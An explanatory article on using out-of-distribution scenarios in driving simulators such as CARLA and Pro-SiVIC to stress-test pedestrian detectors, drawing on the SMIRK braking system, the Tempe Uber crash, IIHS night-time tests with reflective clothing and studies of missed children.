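# Out-of-distribution scenarios in simulated driving as stress tests for pedestrian detection

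## Pedestrian detectors, driving simulators and the meaning of "out-of-distribution"

A pedestrian detector is a model that marks the people in a camera image or other sensor reading and gives each mark a confidence score. Automatic emergency brakes and self-driving cars rely on these detectors to tell when someone is in the way. A detector learns from example images, and the range and frequency of conditions in those images make up its training distribution. A condition that is absent from the images, or very rare in them, is out-of-distribution (OOD) for that detector. For instance, a person in a wheelchair is OOD if none of the images showed a wheelchair.

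Driving simulators are programs that compute a virtual road with its traffic, people and weather. Engineers use them to deliberately expose a detector to OOD conditions and to repeat those conditions exactly. An OOD scenario is a simulated traffic situation with at least one such condition. Running it is a stress test because the detector and the car must operate in conditions that the training examples barely cover.

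### What a detector takes in and puts out

SMIRK is a convenient example because its developers published nearly everything about it. It is an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians, built by a group of Swedish research institutes and companies to run only in simulation. Its detector takes in camera images of 752 by 480 pixels and draws boxes around what may be people (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*). The detector belongs to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which processes each image in a single pass. The model divides the image into a grid, each cell proposes boxes with confidence scores, and a last step removes duplicate boxes.

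Developers then have to choose a confidence threshold, the score below which the system ignores a box. Borg and colleagues chose 0.448. At that threshold, the detector produced about one false positive per thousand images on the 27,843 images set aside for this purpose, which was the highest rate their requirements allowed.

Suppose one frame shows a man crossing an empty road and, further off, a traffic cone. The man's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, so its area is 4,000 pixels. The detector returns a box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, with a confidence of 0.80. It also returns a box around the cone, with a confidence of 0.46. Both scores exceed 0.448, so both boxes count as detections.

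Whether the first box is good enough depends on its intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and the true box divided by the area the two cover together:

IoU = 3,000 / (4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000) = 0.6

Borg and colleagues require at least 0.5, so the detector has found the man. The box around the cone matches no pedestrian and is a false positive. If the man's score had been 0.40, the threshold would have removed his box and he would have been a miss, a pedestrian who is present but not detected. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would remove the cone's box, but also the box of any real person who scores between 0.448 and 0.5.

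The IoU cut-off can give odd results. If the man's predicted box is shifted by 20 pixels instead of 10, the IoU drops to 0.33. SMIRK's scoring counts this as a false positive but not as a miss, because it counts a miss only when an image has no predicted box. Other conventions would count the man as missed too. But half the box still lies on the man, and a car that braked for it would be right to brake. Borg and colleagues show a real case of this sort, with an IoU of 0.3, where the true box was much larger than the predicted one, probably because a single pixel of the person showed below the visible arm and stretched the true box. They conclude that scores on single frames cannot replace tests of the whole braking system.

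### What the simulator does at each step

Three simulators recur in this research. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source city-driving simulator of the same name, built on the Unreal game engine. Pro-SiVIC, in which SMIRK runs, is a commercial product that ESI Group's *ESI Pro-SiVIC™ 2016* (2016) presents as a tool for virtual tests of a vehicle's on-board sensors. LG's SVL Simulator, originally called LGSVL, is an open-source program built on the Unity game engine. Rong, Shin and colleagues connected it to two complete driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, in *LGSVL Simulator* (2020).

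SVL is now mostly of historical interest because LG suspended active development of it in January 2022, according to minutes of the Autoware Foundation (2022). CARLA is still being developed, and its *release 0.10.0* (2024) moved to a newer version of Unreal. Its developers expected the old and new versions to coexist because some models and functions had not yet been transferred.

All three work in the same cycle:

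1. The simulator holds a scene, which consists of 3D models of the road, the buildings, the cars and the people, each with a position, together with the weather and the light.
2. From that scene it renders the image that the car's camera would record, and the readings of any other sensors.
3. The detector takes the image and returns its boxes.
4. The control software turns those boxes into a command for steering, throttle and brake.
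5. The simulator applies the command, moves the car and everyone else forward by one time step, and so arrives at a new scene.

In CARLA, a server program does the first, second and fifth of these jobs, and a client program does the rest. CARLA's documentation gives an example with a step of 0.05 seconds, in which a car at 70 km/h covers just under a metre. It also describes a synchronous mode in which the server waits for the client before simulating the next step. Without this wait, simulated pedestrians keep walking while a slow detector is still calculating, so the test's outcome depends on the speed of the computer.

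In a closed-loop test, the system's output steers or brakes the simulated car, which changes the next image. Missing a person in one frame may be harmless if the detector finds them a tenth of a second later and the car still stops, but the same miss at ten metres may end in a collision. A less demanding alternative is to record images first and run the detector on them afterwards. Borg and colleagues recorded SMIRK's training images in advance, with the car parked while simulated people walked past it in 4,928 scripted variations. They scored the detector on held-out recordings before testing the braking system as a whole.

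The simulator has the true position of every person because it draws the image from those positions. CARLA provides the exact location and bounding box of every moving object, and Pro-SiVIC supplies a second image that marks which pixels belong to the pedestrian. On real footage, people have to draw the boxes, which Rong and colleagues call slow, costly and error-prone. They also point out that a tester can feed the true positions straight to the planning software and skip the detector. If the car still hits the pedestrian, something other than detection is at fault.

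### Out-of-distribution and outside the design domain

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its maker says it is meant to work. The abbreviation is easily confused with OOD. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow: a single-lane country road, clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or keeps a constant speed and direction. Nothing guarantees that this written commitment covers the same conditions as the training distribution, which is a property of a collection of images.

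Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign detector for European cars to illustrate the difference between being outside the operational design domain (ODD) and being out-of-distribution (OOD). A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD but still OOD for the model. They also count a sign as OOD if the model failed to learn it because of how its developers set up the training. This seems to stretch the term too far, because any blind spot would then be OOD, and a tester could not establish that a condition was OOD without first seeing the detector fail on it. If OOD means only that something is absent from the training data or very rare in it, testers can check the data before they run a test.

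SMIRK shows that the ODD can be much broader than the training data, even in a small project. The developers included all eight human figures from Pro-SiVIC's catalogue in the ODD but trained on only three: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in business clothes. The other five, including a child and a construction worker, went into the test sets, so the system was supposed to detect figures that its detector had not been trained on.

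| | In the training data | Absent from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | A man in casual clothes crosses a country road in clear daylight (SMIRK) | A construction worker crosses the same road (SMIRK) |
| **Outside the ODD** | A pedestrian at night, where the images include night streets but the maker approves daytime use only (invented example) | A pedestrian in heavy snowfall (SMIRK) |

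The top right cell deserves the most attention from testers, because the maker has promised that the system will work there but the training data has no examples of it. The construction worker's unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, though, since he has the same upright outline as the man in casual clothes. Borg and colleagues did not call him OOD, and reserved that term for the spheres, cubes and other plain shapes that SMIRK should not brake for.

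Because OOD is relative to the training data, the same scene can be in-distribution for one detector and OOD for another. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, treat the step from synthetic images to real ones as a distribution shift in its own right. A detector trained on photographs faces the reverse shift, because every rendered image differs in some way from its training data, even an image of an ordinary man on a pavement.

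### Changed looks, new kinds of thing, unfamiliar behaviour

Hodge and colleagues define a covariate shift as a change in the distribution p(*x*) of images *x* while the relation p(*y*|*x*) between an image and its correct label *y* stays the same. Their example is a model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a person is the same. Fog and a camera that has started to blur have the same effect. A semantic shift is a change in the labels, for instance when a class of object appears that was not in the training data.

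A person in a wheelchair is hard to place under these definitions. If the detector's only class is "pedestrian", that label is still correct, and formally only the look of the image has changed. If the detector also has a class for cyclists, it may draw an accurate box around the person but label them a cyclist. MattRoweEAIF (2025) mentions this confusion with bicycle riders in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, which announces a wheelchair model for CARLA's pedestrians. It still makes sense to treat the wheelchair and fog as separate kinds of test. Fog degrades the whole image and can be thickened gradually until the detector fails, while a wheelchair is either present or absent and changes only one person's outline in an otherwise clear image.

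Unfamiliar behaviour is different again, because each frame may look ordinary. SMIRK's simulated pedestrians all walk in a straight line at constant speed, and the system calculates the time to a collision by assuming that the car and the pedestrian will keep moving as they are. Someone who walks halfway across the road, stops and turns back breaks that assumption, so the car could brake too late even if a frame-by-frame detector found them in every image. Some behaviour also changes how a person looks. Someone lying on the road has an unfamiliar shape, and SMIRK's requirements cover only upright people. Testers cannot count on a simulator to produce odd behaviour unprompted. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for example, programmed CARLA's pedestrians to favour pavements and marked crossings and to try to keep away from cars.

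### Rare, difficult and adversarial cases

Whether something is OOD for a detector depends only on how rare it is in the training data, not on the road. CARLA gives its pedestrians random accessories, including guitar cases. A set of CARLA training images may contain hundreds of people with guitar cases, far more than would appear on most streets, and such people are then not OOD for a detector trained on those images. Nobody has fixed how many examples the training data can contain of something that still counts as "very rare".

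Being out-of-distribution is also different from being hard to detect. Partly hidden pedestrians are hard to detect, but they are in-distribution for SMIRK, whose data requirements call for pedestrians at different levels of occlusion. A person in a costume that appears in no training image is out-of-distribution, but may be easy to detect against an empty road.

Adversarial images come from an attack on one particular model. The attacker computes how to change each pixel to increase the detector's error, a procedure called gradient ascent on the loss, and alters the image to match. Such images may or may not be OOD. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe adversarial training, in which developers create these images and train the model on them, making images of that kind part of the training distribution. The automotive safety standard ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks from its scope.

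### Detectors with a very large training history

All of this assumes that the contents of the training data are known. SMIRK's developers started from an untrained network, used only their own images and put them online, so anyone can confirm that none of them shows a construction worker. Many newer detectors instead start from a network already trained on a very large image collection, which their developers then fine-tune (train further) on a smaller set of labelled scenes. Hofmeijer and colleagues discuss several that build on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text.

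With such a detector, the claim "no wheelchairs in the training data" is close to impossible to verify. The collection may not be public, and even if it is, its labels may not mention wheelchairs. The network may also have processed thousands of photographs of wheelchair users during pretraining, but no examples in the later stage in which a wheelchair user was boxed as a pedestrian. Whether the wheelchair is OOD then depends on which stage's training data is meant.

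Hofmeijer and colleagues report that even large pretrained models lose performance on data outside their domain, especially in specialised fields. Among the detectors they review, one family with massive pretraining held up well under distribution shift, while detectors with smaller training sets degraded substantially in a 2023 benchmark by Mao and colleagues. More data therefore helps, but testers cannot tell from this which conditions a detector can now handle.

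A study can make a modest claim that a condition is OOD by naming the fine-tuning set, showing that the condition is missing from it, and acknowledging that the pretraining data may have contained it. If OOD instead meant any condition on which the detector does badly, "the detector fails on OOD scenes" would be true by definition, and a half-hidden pedestrian would count as OOD just for being hard to see.

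## Why unfamiliar conditions matter for pedestrian safety

A condition that a detector rarely meets can still cause a large share of its misses. Suppose that one encounter with a pedestrian in 10,000 involves an unfamiliar condition, such as a wheelchair, and that the detector misses half of these people. In all other encounters it misses one person in 10,000. Over 10,000 encounters, the expected misses are:

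- unfamiliar condition: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- everything else: 9,999 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.0

In 10,000 encounters, the unfamiliar condition causes 0.5 of roughly 1.5 expected misses, or a third of them. These misses barely lower the detection rate, which is 99.985% for all people and 99.99% for people in ordinary conditions. Because the condition occurs about once in 10,000 encounters, a random test set of that size has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it, and a tester would need about a million encounters to collect 100.

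As the detector improves in ordinary conditions, the unfamiliar condition accounts for a larger share of its misses. If it misses only one ordinary pedestrian in 100,000, the unfamiliar condition causes five out of six misses. The risk also falls on the same people each time. A wheelchair user faces a 50% chance of being missed at every encounter, whatever the detector's average miss rate is.

These numbers are invented, and they count misses rather than collisions, but real averages can hide equally large differences between conditions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that automatic braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

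A test score predicts performance on the road only if the road has the same mix of conditions as the test set. Hodge and colleagues note that developers often assume the two match, and call this the closed-world assumption.

### Why confidence need not fall

If a detector's confidence dropped whenever an image was unfamiliar, the car could slow down in response. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this drop, because it adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors on the training images and doesn't control the model's output on very different ones.

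A toy detector shows the problem. It measures a single feature *f*, the strength of upright, leg-like edges in part of an image, and computes its confidence that the part shows a pedestrian as

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(2*f* − 4))

In the training images, traffic cones have an *f* of about 1 and people have an *f* of about 3. The formula separates them well, giving cones a confidence of 0.12 and people 0.88. But a stack of fence posts, which no training image showed, has an *f* of 6 and gets a confidence of 0.9997, higher than a typical person in the training data. Someone sitting in a wheelchair, whose legs produce few upright edges, has an *f* of 0.5 and gets a confidence of 0.05, lower than a cone.

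The second error, missing a pedestrian, is more dangerous. When the score falls below the threshold, the detector draws no box, and the rest of the car's software receives the same output as for an empty road. A low pedestrian score can mean either that there is clearly nobody there or that the image is unlike anything in the training data. Real detectors do sometimes become less confident on strange images, but testers can't count on this.

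### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road lit by streetlights, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB, 2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct, second by second, what the system computed about her. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and most of the later classifications came from the lidar, a laser scanner.

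| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
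| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object, so it lost the evidence that she was steadily walking across the road. It then predicted that she would stay still if she was classed as an unknown object, or travel along the traffic lane if she was in one and classed as a vehicle or bicycle.

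Even a correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

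The evidence is too incomplete to call this a clear case of an out-of-distribution pedestrian. The investigators describe the system's design and behaviour but not the images used to train its classifier. A person pushing a bicycle may have been rare in those images, or the classifier may have handled a familiar sight badly. The software's failure to account for people crossing between junctions is better documented, but Uber knew that people did this. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed between junctions. Uber also trained its operators to expect them.

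The crash also had causes unrelated to detection. The NTSB judged that the probable cause was the human operator's distraction, as she was streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency brake to avoid radar interference. Uber's software also withheld hard braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, because the developers worried about false alarms. The car was still moving at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

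### Reflective clothing

IIHS tested three 2023 cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, on a track in the dark. Each car approached at 25 mph while an adult-sized dummy crossed its path at a right angle. The researchers varied the light on the crossing and dressed the dummy in black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing.

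The Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. The other two hit it in 84% (CR-V) and 88% (CX-5) of their runs, figures that cover all the outfits and not just the reflective ones. With low beams, they reduced their speed on average by these amounts:

| Car and added light | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
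| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

The last column is striking because these strips help human drivers recognise a walking person. IIHS could not say why the two systems failed on them. The strips may have been missing from the training data, or the reflected headlights may have interfered with the camera in a way that more training images would not fix. The study covers only three cars, and the Forester shows that the problem is avoidable.

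Later tests by AAA, the American motorists' association, had similar results. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the braking systems that AAA tested avoided no night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. The effect of high-visibility clothing still varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### Children in street images

The largest of these comparisons concerns ordinary pedestrians. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight published detectors on four collections of real street images and compared miss rates for different groups of pedestrians. They labelled the ages of 20,115 pedestrians and included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden, if at all.

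On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. The paper describes the proportion of undetected children as "20.14% higher", but this figure is the difference in percentage points. The detectors missed children about 85% more often than adults. The gap appeared in all eight detectors. At night, the miss rates rose to 63.20% for children and 37.72% for adults.

Only 591 of the labelled pedestrians, about 3%, were children, so removing every child from the test would lower the overall miss rate only slightly, from about 24.3% to 23.75%. This repeats the earlier calculation with measured numbers, although the proportion of children in a test set may differ from the proportion among pedestrians on the street.

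It is unclear whether children are out-of-distribution for these detectors, because Li and colleagues counted children in the test images, not the training data. They suggest a simpler explanation for the missed detections: children are smaller, so they give a detector less visual information. If size is the main cause, a sharper camera might help more than training on more pictures of children. The detectors are research models from 2023 or earlier, so their miss rates should not be read as those of cars now on sale.

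### A collision with little that was unfamiliar

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a tall SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). Police said in a preliminary account that the child entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard (Axios, *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026).

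Little about Waymo's collision with a child in California seems unfamiliar. A child running out from behind a parked car is one of the best-known dangers in driving, and the NTSB's Tempe report used a hidden pedestrian darting into the road as a standard example of an emergency. *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California* quotes Waymo's claim that its system "immediately detected" the child as they began to emerge. If that is right, the detector worked, but the car didn't have enough distance to stop.

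Waymo used its own model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so the difference would matter, but the estimate comes from the company under investigation. The comparison also takes the approach speed of 17 mph as given. When the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened its inquiry, it noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have gone slower there. More training images of children would not resolve the question of approach speed, because that speed is chosen before there is any child to detect.

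### Hazards without a malfunction

No part of Uber's system reported a fault during the Tempe crash. The software discarded the woman's tracking history and delayed braking because its developers had designed it to do so. The older automotive standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards from systems that work as designed but have inadequate perception or design.

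Borg and colleagues describe the process, which they applied to SMIRK using a draft of the standard. Developers start from the system's requirements and work out how it could cause harm. Where the risk is unacceptable, they look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off the hazardous behaviour. Reflective strips at night are a triggering condition for the CR-V's brake. If the system is not expected to respond well enough to a condition, they have to change the system or its requirements.

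Verification tests the system against hazardous scenarios that the developers already know about. Validation searches for unknown ones, which are added to the known set once found. Developers try to make both kinds less likely until they can accept the remaining risk, part of which they can only estimate. The IIHS study revealed a hazard to any maker that had never tested reflective strips, but pedestrians wearing them are no safer until the maker changes its braking system.

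ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this reasoning to machine learning. Under it, developers should set safety requirements for the trained model itself, specify and check its data, and keep monitoring the model once it is in use. In the case of the reflective strips, developers would check whether the data requirements ever included people wearing such strips. Hodge and colleagues similarly list completeness and balance among the properties that a safety argument should show for a dataset.

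Neither document lists scenes that every pedestrian detector must pass. Consumer ratings do use fixed tests, but these hold most conditions constant so that cars can be compared. In the standard IIHS test, the adult and child dummies both wear black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned the second-best rating, "advanced", in the institute's earlier night-time evaluation, but that rating gave no indication that the car would fail to respond to a person in reflective strips.

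The Tempe case shows a similar gap. Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, had found that a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of driver-assistance technology could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. Thatcham Research in Britain had to build a special track test, with a motorised dummy and a bicycle, to learn how a standard version of the Tempe car would have responded at a higher speed to a woman pushing a bicycle. The Volvo avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

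### Why testers use simulation, and what they can leave out

Track tests like these are slow. IIHS tried 13 combinations of clothing, road lighting and headlights on each car, all at one speed and one crossing angle. Five speeds and four angles would have made 260 combinations, each with several runs. Some combinations are also too dangerous to stage with people. Waiting for the combinations to occur on real roads is even slower, as the opening arithmetic shows. Li and colleagues had to leave fog and snow out of their study because their real images contained so little of either.

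A simulator can produce fog on demand, change a pedestrian's clothes while everything else stays the same, and replay an accident. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 revision of its software. The company reported that the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and would have braked in time. This is useful evidence that the revision addressed that crash, but much weaker evidence that it would prevent future ones, because the developers knew which scene the software had to handle.

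The most serious objection to the method is that testers can only build scenarios they can imagine. The Tempe crash is a weaker example of this than it seems, because Uber had imagined people crossing between junctions and had trained its operators for them. Someone still had to turn that knowledge into a test and act on the result.

Another weakness of the objection is that ordinary conditions can combine to produce surprising results. In the IIHS results, the CX-5 braked harder for a dummy in a reflective jacket than for one in black clothing on an unlit road, but less hard under 20 lux of light. The CR-V slowed by 95% for a dummy in white under 10 lux, but by only 62% under 20 lux. Few testers would have guessed either result, but a computer can find such cases by trying many combinations.

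But a simulator can combine only the elements it has. If its pedestrians' clothing has no reflective strips, or if it renders the strips as plain grey cloth, it can run a million night-time crossings and never reproduce what IIHS found with a dummy on a track. Someone first has to notice in the real world what the simulator is missing.

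## Building an unfamiliar scene

CARLA's wheelchair user is easy to add to a simulated road, but a meaningful test takes more work. If the detector misses the person, the tester should be able to show that the training images contained no wheelchair users, that a human would have recognised the person in the same image, and that the car had room to stop.

A tester can work in this order:

1. List what the training data contain.
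2. Choose a condition that is missing from the list but inside the operational design domain.
3. Build or import the figures, movements, objects and weather it needs.
4. Compare the finished images with the training data.
5. Check that people recognise the pedestrian and that a careful driver could avoid the collision.
6. Fix the random seed and record the true labels.

### Listing the training data

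If the training images came from a simulator, the scripts that generated them show which conditions and objects they include. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to a set of CARLA images in *SDAC*. The training set has 1,861 clear-weather images, with cars, people, motorcycles and bicycles labelled. Each of the four test sets adds something missing from the training set: rain and fog (396 images), trucks and buses (377), obstacles such as boxes and traffic cones (375), and accidents in which a person lies on the road near an overturned vehicle (297). A detector trained from scratch on only the training set will not have seen any of these additions.

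The accident images combine a person lying down with a wreck, and some also have rain or fog. If a detector misses the person, the cause may be the posture, the wreck or the weather. To test posture alone, a tester would record the person lying on an empty road in clear weather, and then standing on the same road in the same conditions.

The contents of real photographs are harder to list because their labels are coarse. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, note that Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street images, has only two labels for humans, one for pedestrians and one for people riding a bicycle or motorcycle. Another collection, nuScenes, has seven, and separates adults from children. The Cityscapes labels don't show whether a pedestrian carries a white cane, so someone has to look at the pictures, though a sample may be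 enough. If a random sample of 3,000 pedestrians contains no canes, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one pedestrian in 1,000 in the whole collection has one.

### Making people behave unusually

A pedestrian's appearance is easier to change in a simulator than their behaviour, since the tester only has to swap one 3D figure for another. Changing behaviour requires a program or a recording to animate the figure.

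CARLA's own pedestrians rarely do anything dangerous, since they favour pavements and marked crossings. *ARCANE-PedSynth* (Riaz, Wielgosz and López Peña, 2026) reports a resulting crossing rate of only 9%, which its program raises to between 40% and 75%. The program lets CARLA walk a person along the pavement, then switches off CARLA's controller and moves the person across the road directly. Each person is always in one of 12 states, including checking the traffic, hesitating, running, stopping in mid-road and turning back. The program grew out of the framework used for an earlier sample dataset in *CARLA-BSP* (Wielgosz, López and Riaz, 2023).

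In the basic version of the program's crossing rule, a person steps out only if every approaching vehicle is far enough away. The program divides each vehicle's distance by its closing speed to get a time to collision, and requires

shortest time to collision > threshold + safety buffer + road width / walking speed

With a threshold of 3 seconds and a buffer of 0.5 seconds, a person walking at 1.4 m/s takes 5 seconds to cross a road 7 metres wide and needs a gap of 3 + 0.5 + 5 = 8.5 seconds, so a car at 10 m/s has to be more than 85 metres away. Someone who follows this rule gives the car little reason to brake. The dangerous scenes come from exceptions to the rule. People who have waited too long, between 6 and 18 seconds depending on their character type, may give up or rush out. Someone in the first 40% of the crossing may turn back when a vehicle gets too close. Riaz and colleagues write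 that, in practice, a person whom the program has picked as a crosser commits to entering the road once the test car is 10 to 40 metres away, which is one to four seconds at 10 m/s.

The movements can also come from a real person. In *Realistic pedestrian behaviour in the CARLA simulator using VR and mocap* (2023), someone wearing virtual-reality glasses and a motion-capture system walks through the simulated street, and a CARLA figure copies their movements. The researchers also converted OpenStreetMap data for a university area into a CARLA map, which reproduced the geometry of a real crossing and the view from it. A live participant reacts naturally to an approaching car, but won't react in exactly the same way twice. Replaying a recording makes the movements repeatable, although the figure then no longer responds to what the car does.

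Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, trained simulated drivers and pedestrians on 336 real close encounters and let them keep learning in CARLA. The learned behaviour takes over from CARLA's autopilot when a collision is less than five seconds away. This produced 198,157 episodes in which drivers and pedestrians try to avoid each other much as people do. If a pedestrian jumps clear, there is no collision even when the car never detected them, so anyone testing a detector has to count missed detections as well as crashes.

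Other changes need only a few settings. In one scenario by Gong and colleagues, a bus is parked in the lane next to the test car's, and a person behind it is about to cross. Each version is defined by four numbers: the car's distance from the bus, the car's speed, the person's speed, and how far away the car is when the person starts to walk. Lowering the last number leaves the car less room to brake, so an easy stop becomes an emergency stop.

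| What changes | How the simulator makes the change | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing and mobility aids | Swaps the 3D figure or attaches an object to it | Wheelchair for pedestrians in CARLA 0.9.16 |
| Posture and movement | Replays recorded motion or runs a behaviour program | People who stop in mid-road or turn back (Riaz and colleagues) |
| Place and occlusion | Loads another map or puts an object between the car and the person | Person hidden by a parked bus (Gong and colleagues) |
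| Light and weather | Sets the sun's height, clouds, rain and fog | Twelve settings, from clear noon to a foggy night (Riaz and colleagues) |
| Background objects | Places models from a library on or beside the road | One to three boxes, cones or similar obstacles per image (Gong and colleagues) |
| Sensor faults | Alters the rendered image before the detector receives it | Noise, or masks over parts of the image (older methods described by Woodlief and colleagues) |

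If a mask over part of the image completely covers a pedestrian, the simulator still labels that person as present, although no detector could find them from that image. The tester has to decide beforehand whether this counts as a miss. It arguably shouldn't in a test of the camera alone, but it should in a test of the whole car, because a car with a blocked camera ought to slow down.

### The small catalogue of human figures

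SMIRK's developers trained on three of their simulator's eight human figures, which left five for testing. They could show those five from many angles and distances, but thousands of images of the same construction worker would still test detection of only one figure.

Suppose a detector would fail on 45% of all the unfamiliar figures that anyone could model. If a tester picks five of these figures at random, the chance that the detector passes on all of them is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Five successes out of five therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level, that the detector fails on more than 40% of unfamiliar figures. Five successes on figures from a catalogue are probably even weaker evidence, because designers don't choose what to model at random and are likely to start with common kinds of people.

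With one 3D model of a wheelchair, a tester can check only whether the detector finds that wheelchair. If the detector misses it and developers add the model to the training images, that wheelchair is no longer OOD. They then need a different one to test whether the detector has learned to recognize wheelchairs in general.

Varying how pedestrians behave doesn't add new bodies. Riaz and colleagues use five character types with walking speeds from 0.6 to 2.0 m/s, which they describe as simplified profiles of a population that in reality varies continuously. Testers can import figures and objects from outside the simulator, which is how StreetHazards, another set of CARLA images, got its unusual objects. But every new figure needs a skeleton that moves properly. A wheelchair user who glides along with motionless arms would be unfamiliar because of the faulty animation rather than the wheelchair.

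### Checking that the images really are unfamiliar

A condition can be missing from the list and still look much like the training data. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured this resemblance with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. They trained it on the driving systems' training images, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. They used the size of the error to measure how unfamiliar an image was.

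The researchers calculated this error for 52 conditions, using 2,000 images of each, and sorted the conditions into three groups. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were among the closest to the training data, and dust storms, forests and night scenes were among the furthest. The ranking has no natural point at which a condition becomes OOD, so the researchers had to choose where to divide it. The error also depended heavily on the method used to edit the images. With one method, the average error rose from 0.074 for the familiar conditions to 0.218 for the unfamiliar ones. With another, it rose only from 0.067 to 0.078.

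This check is not sensitive enough to detect a change to one person. In the first section's example, the man's box covered 4,000 pixels, about 1% of the image's 360,960. If he had been in a wheelchair and the autoencoder had rebuilt him badly, the error for the whole image would barely have changed. A tester could run the check on the cropped box instead, or rely on the list of training data.

### Checking that the test is fair

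The next check is whether a human can see the pedestrian. A simple way to find out is to show people the frame from the moment when the car has to start braking and ask them to mark everyone in it, without telling them where to look. The timing matters because a person who is obvious at 10 metres may be a smudge at 40. If the viewers miss the pedestrian too, the scene tests the camera's resolution more than the detector's training.

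Studies differ in how much agreement they require. Baresi and colleagues accepted a judgement when at least two thirds of the participants agreed. Woodlief and colleagues inspected images themselves and rejected any that at least one of the three found unrealistic. This rule discards more good images but lets fewer bad ones through. Participants in the first study compared the shape of the road in two pictures, while the second study asked whether the image could exist in the real world. Neither study asked specifically about pedestrians.

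The car also needs room to stop. Suppose it travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is realistic on a dry road. Its stopping distance is

13.9 × 1 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres

At this speed, the car can stop for a pedestrian who steps out 35 metres ahead but not for one who steps out 15 metres ahead, however good its detector is. The ARCANE-PedSynth program sends pedestrians into the road when the car is 10 to 40 metres away, so its scenes would include both cases. This mix is fine for the program's purpose, which is to produce training data for predicting who will cross, but anyone who reuses the scenes to test brakes has to separate the two cases first.

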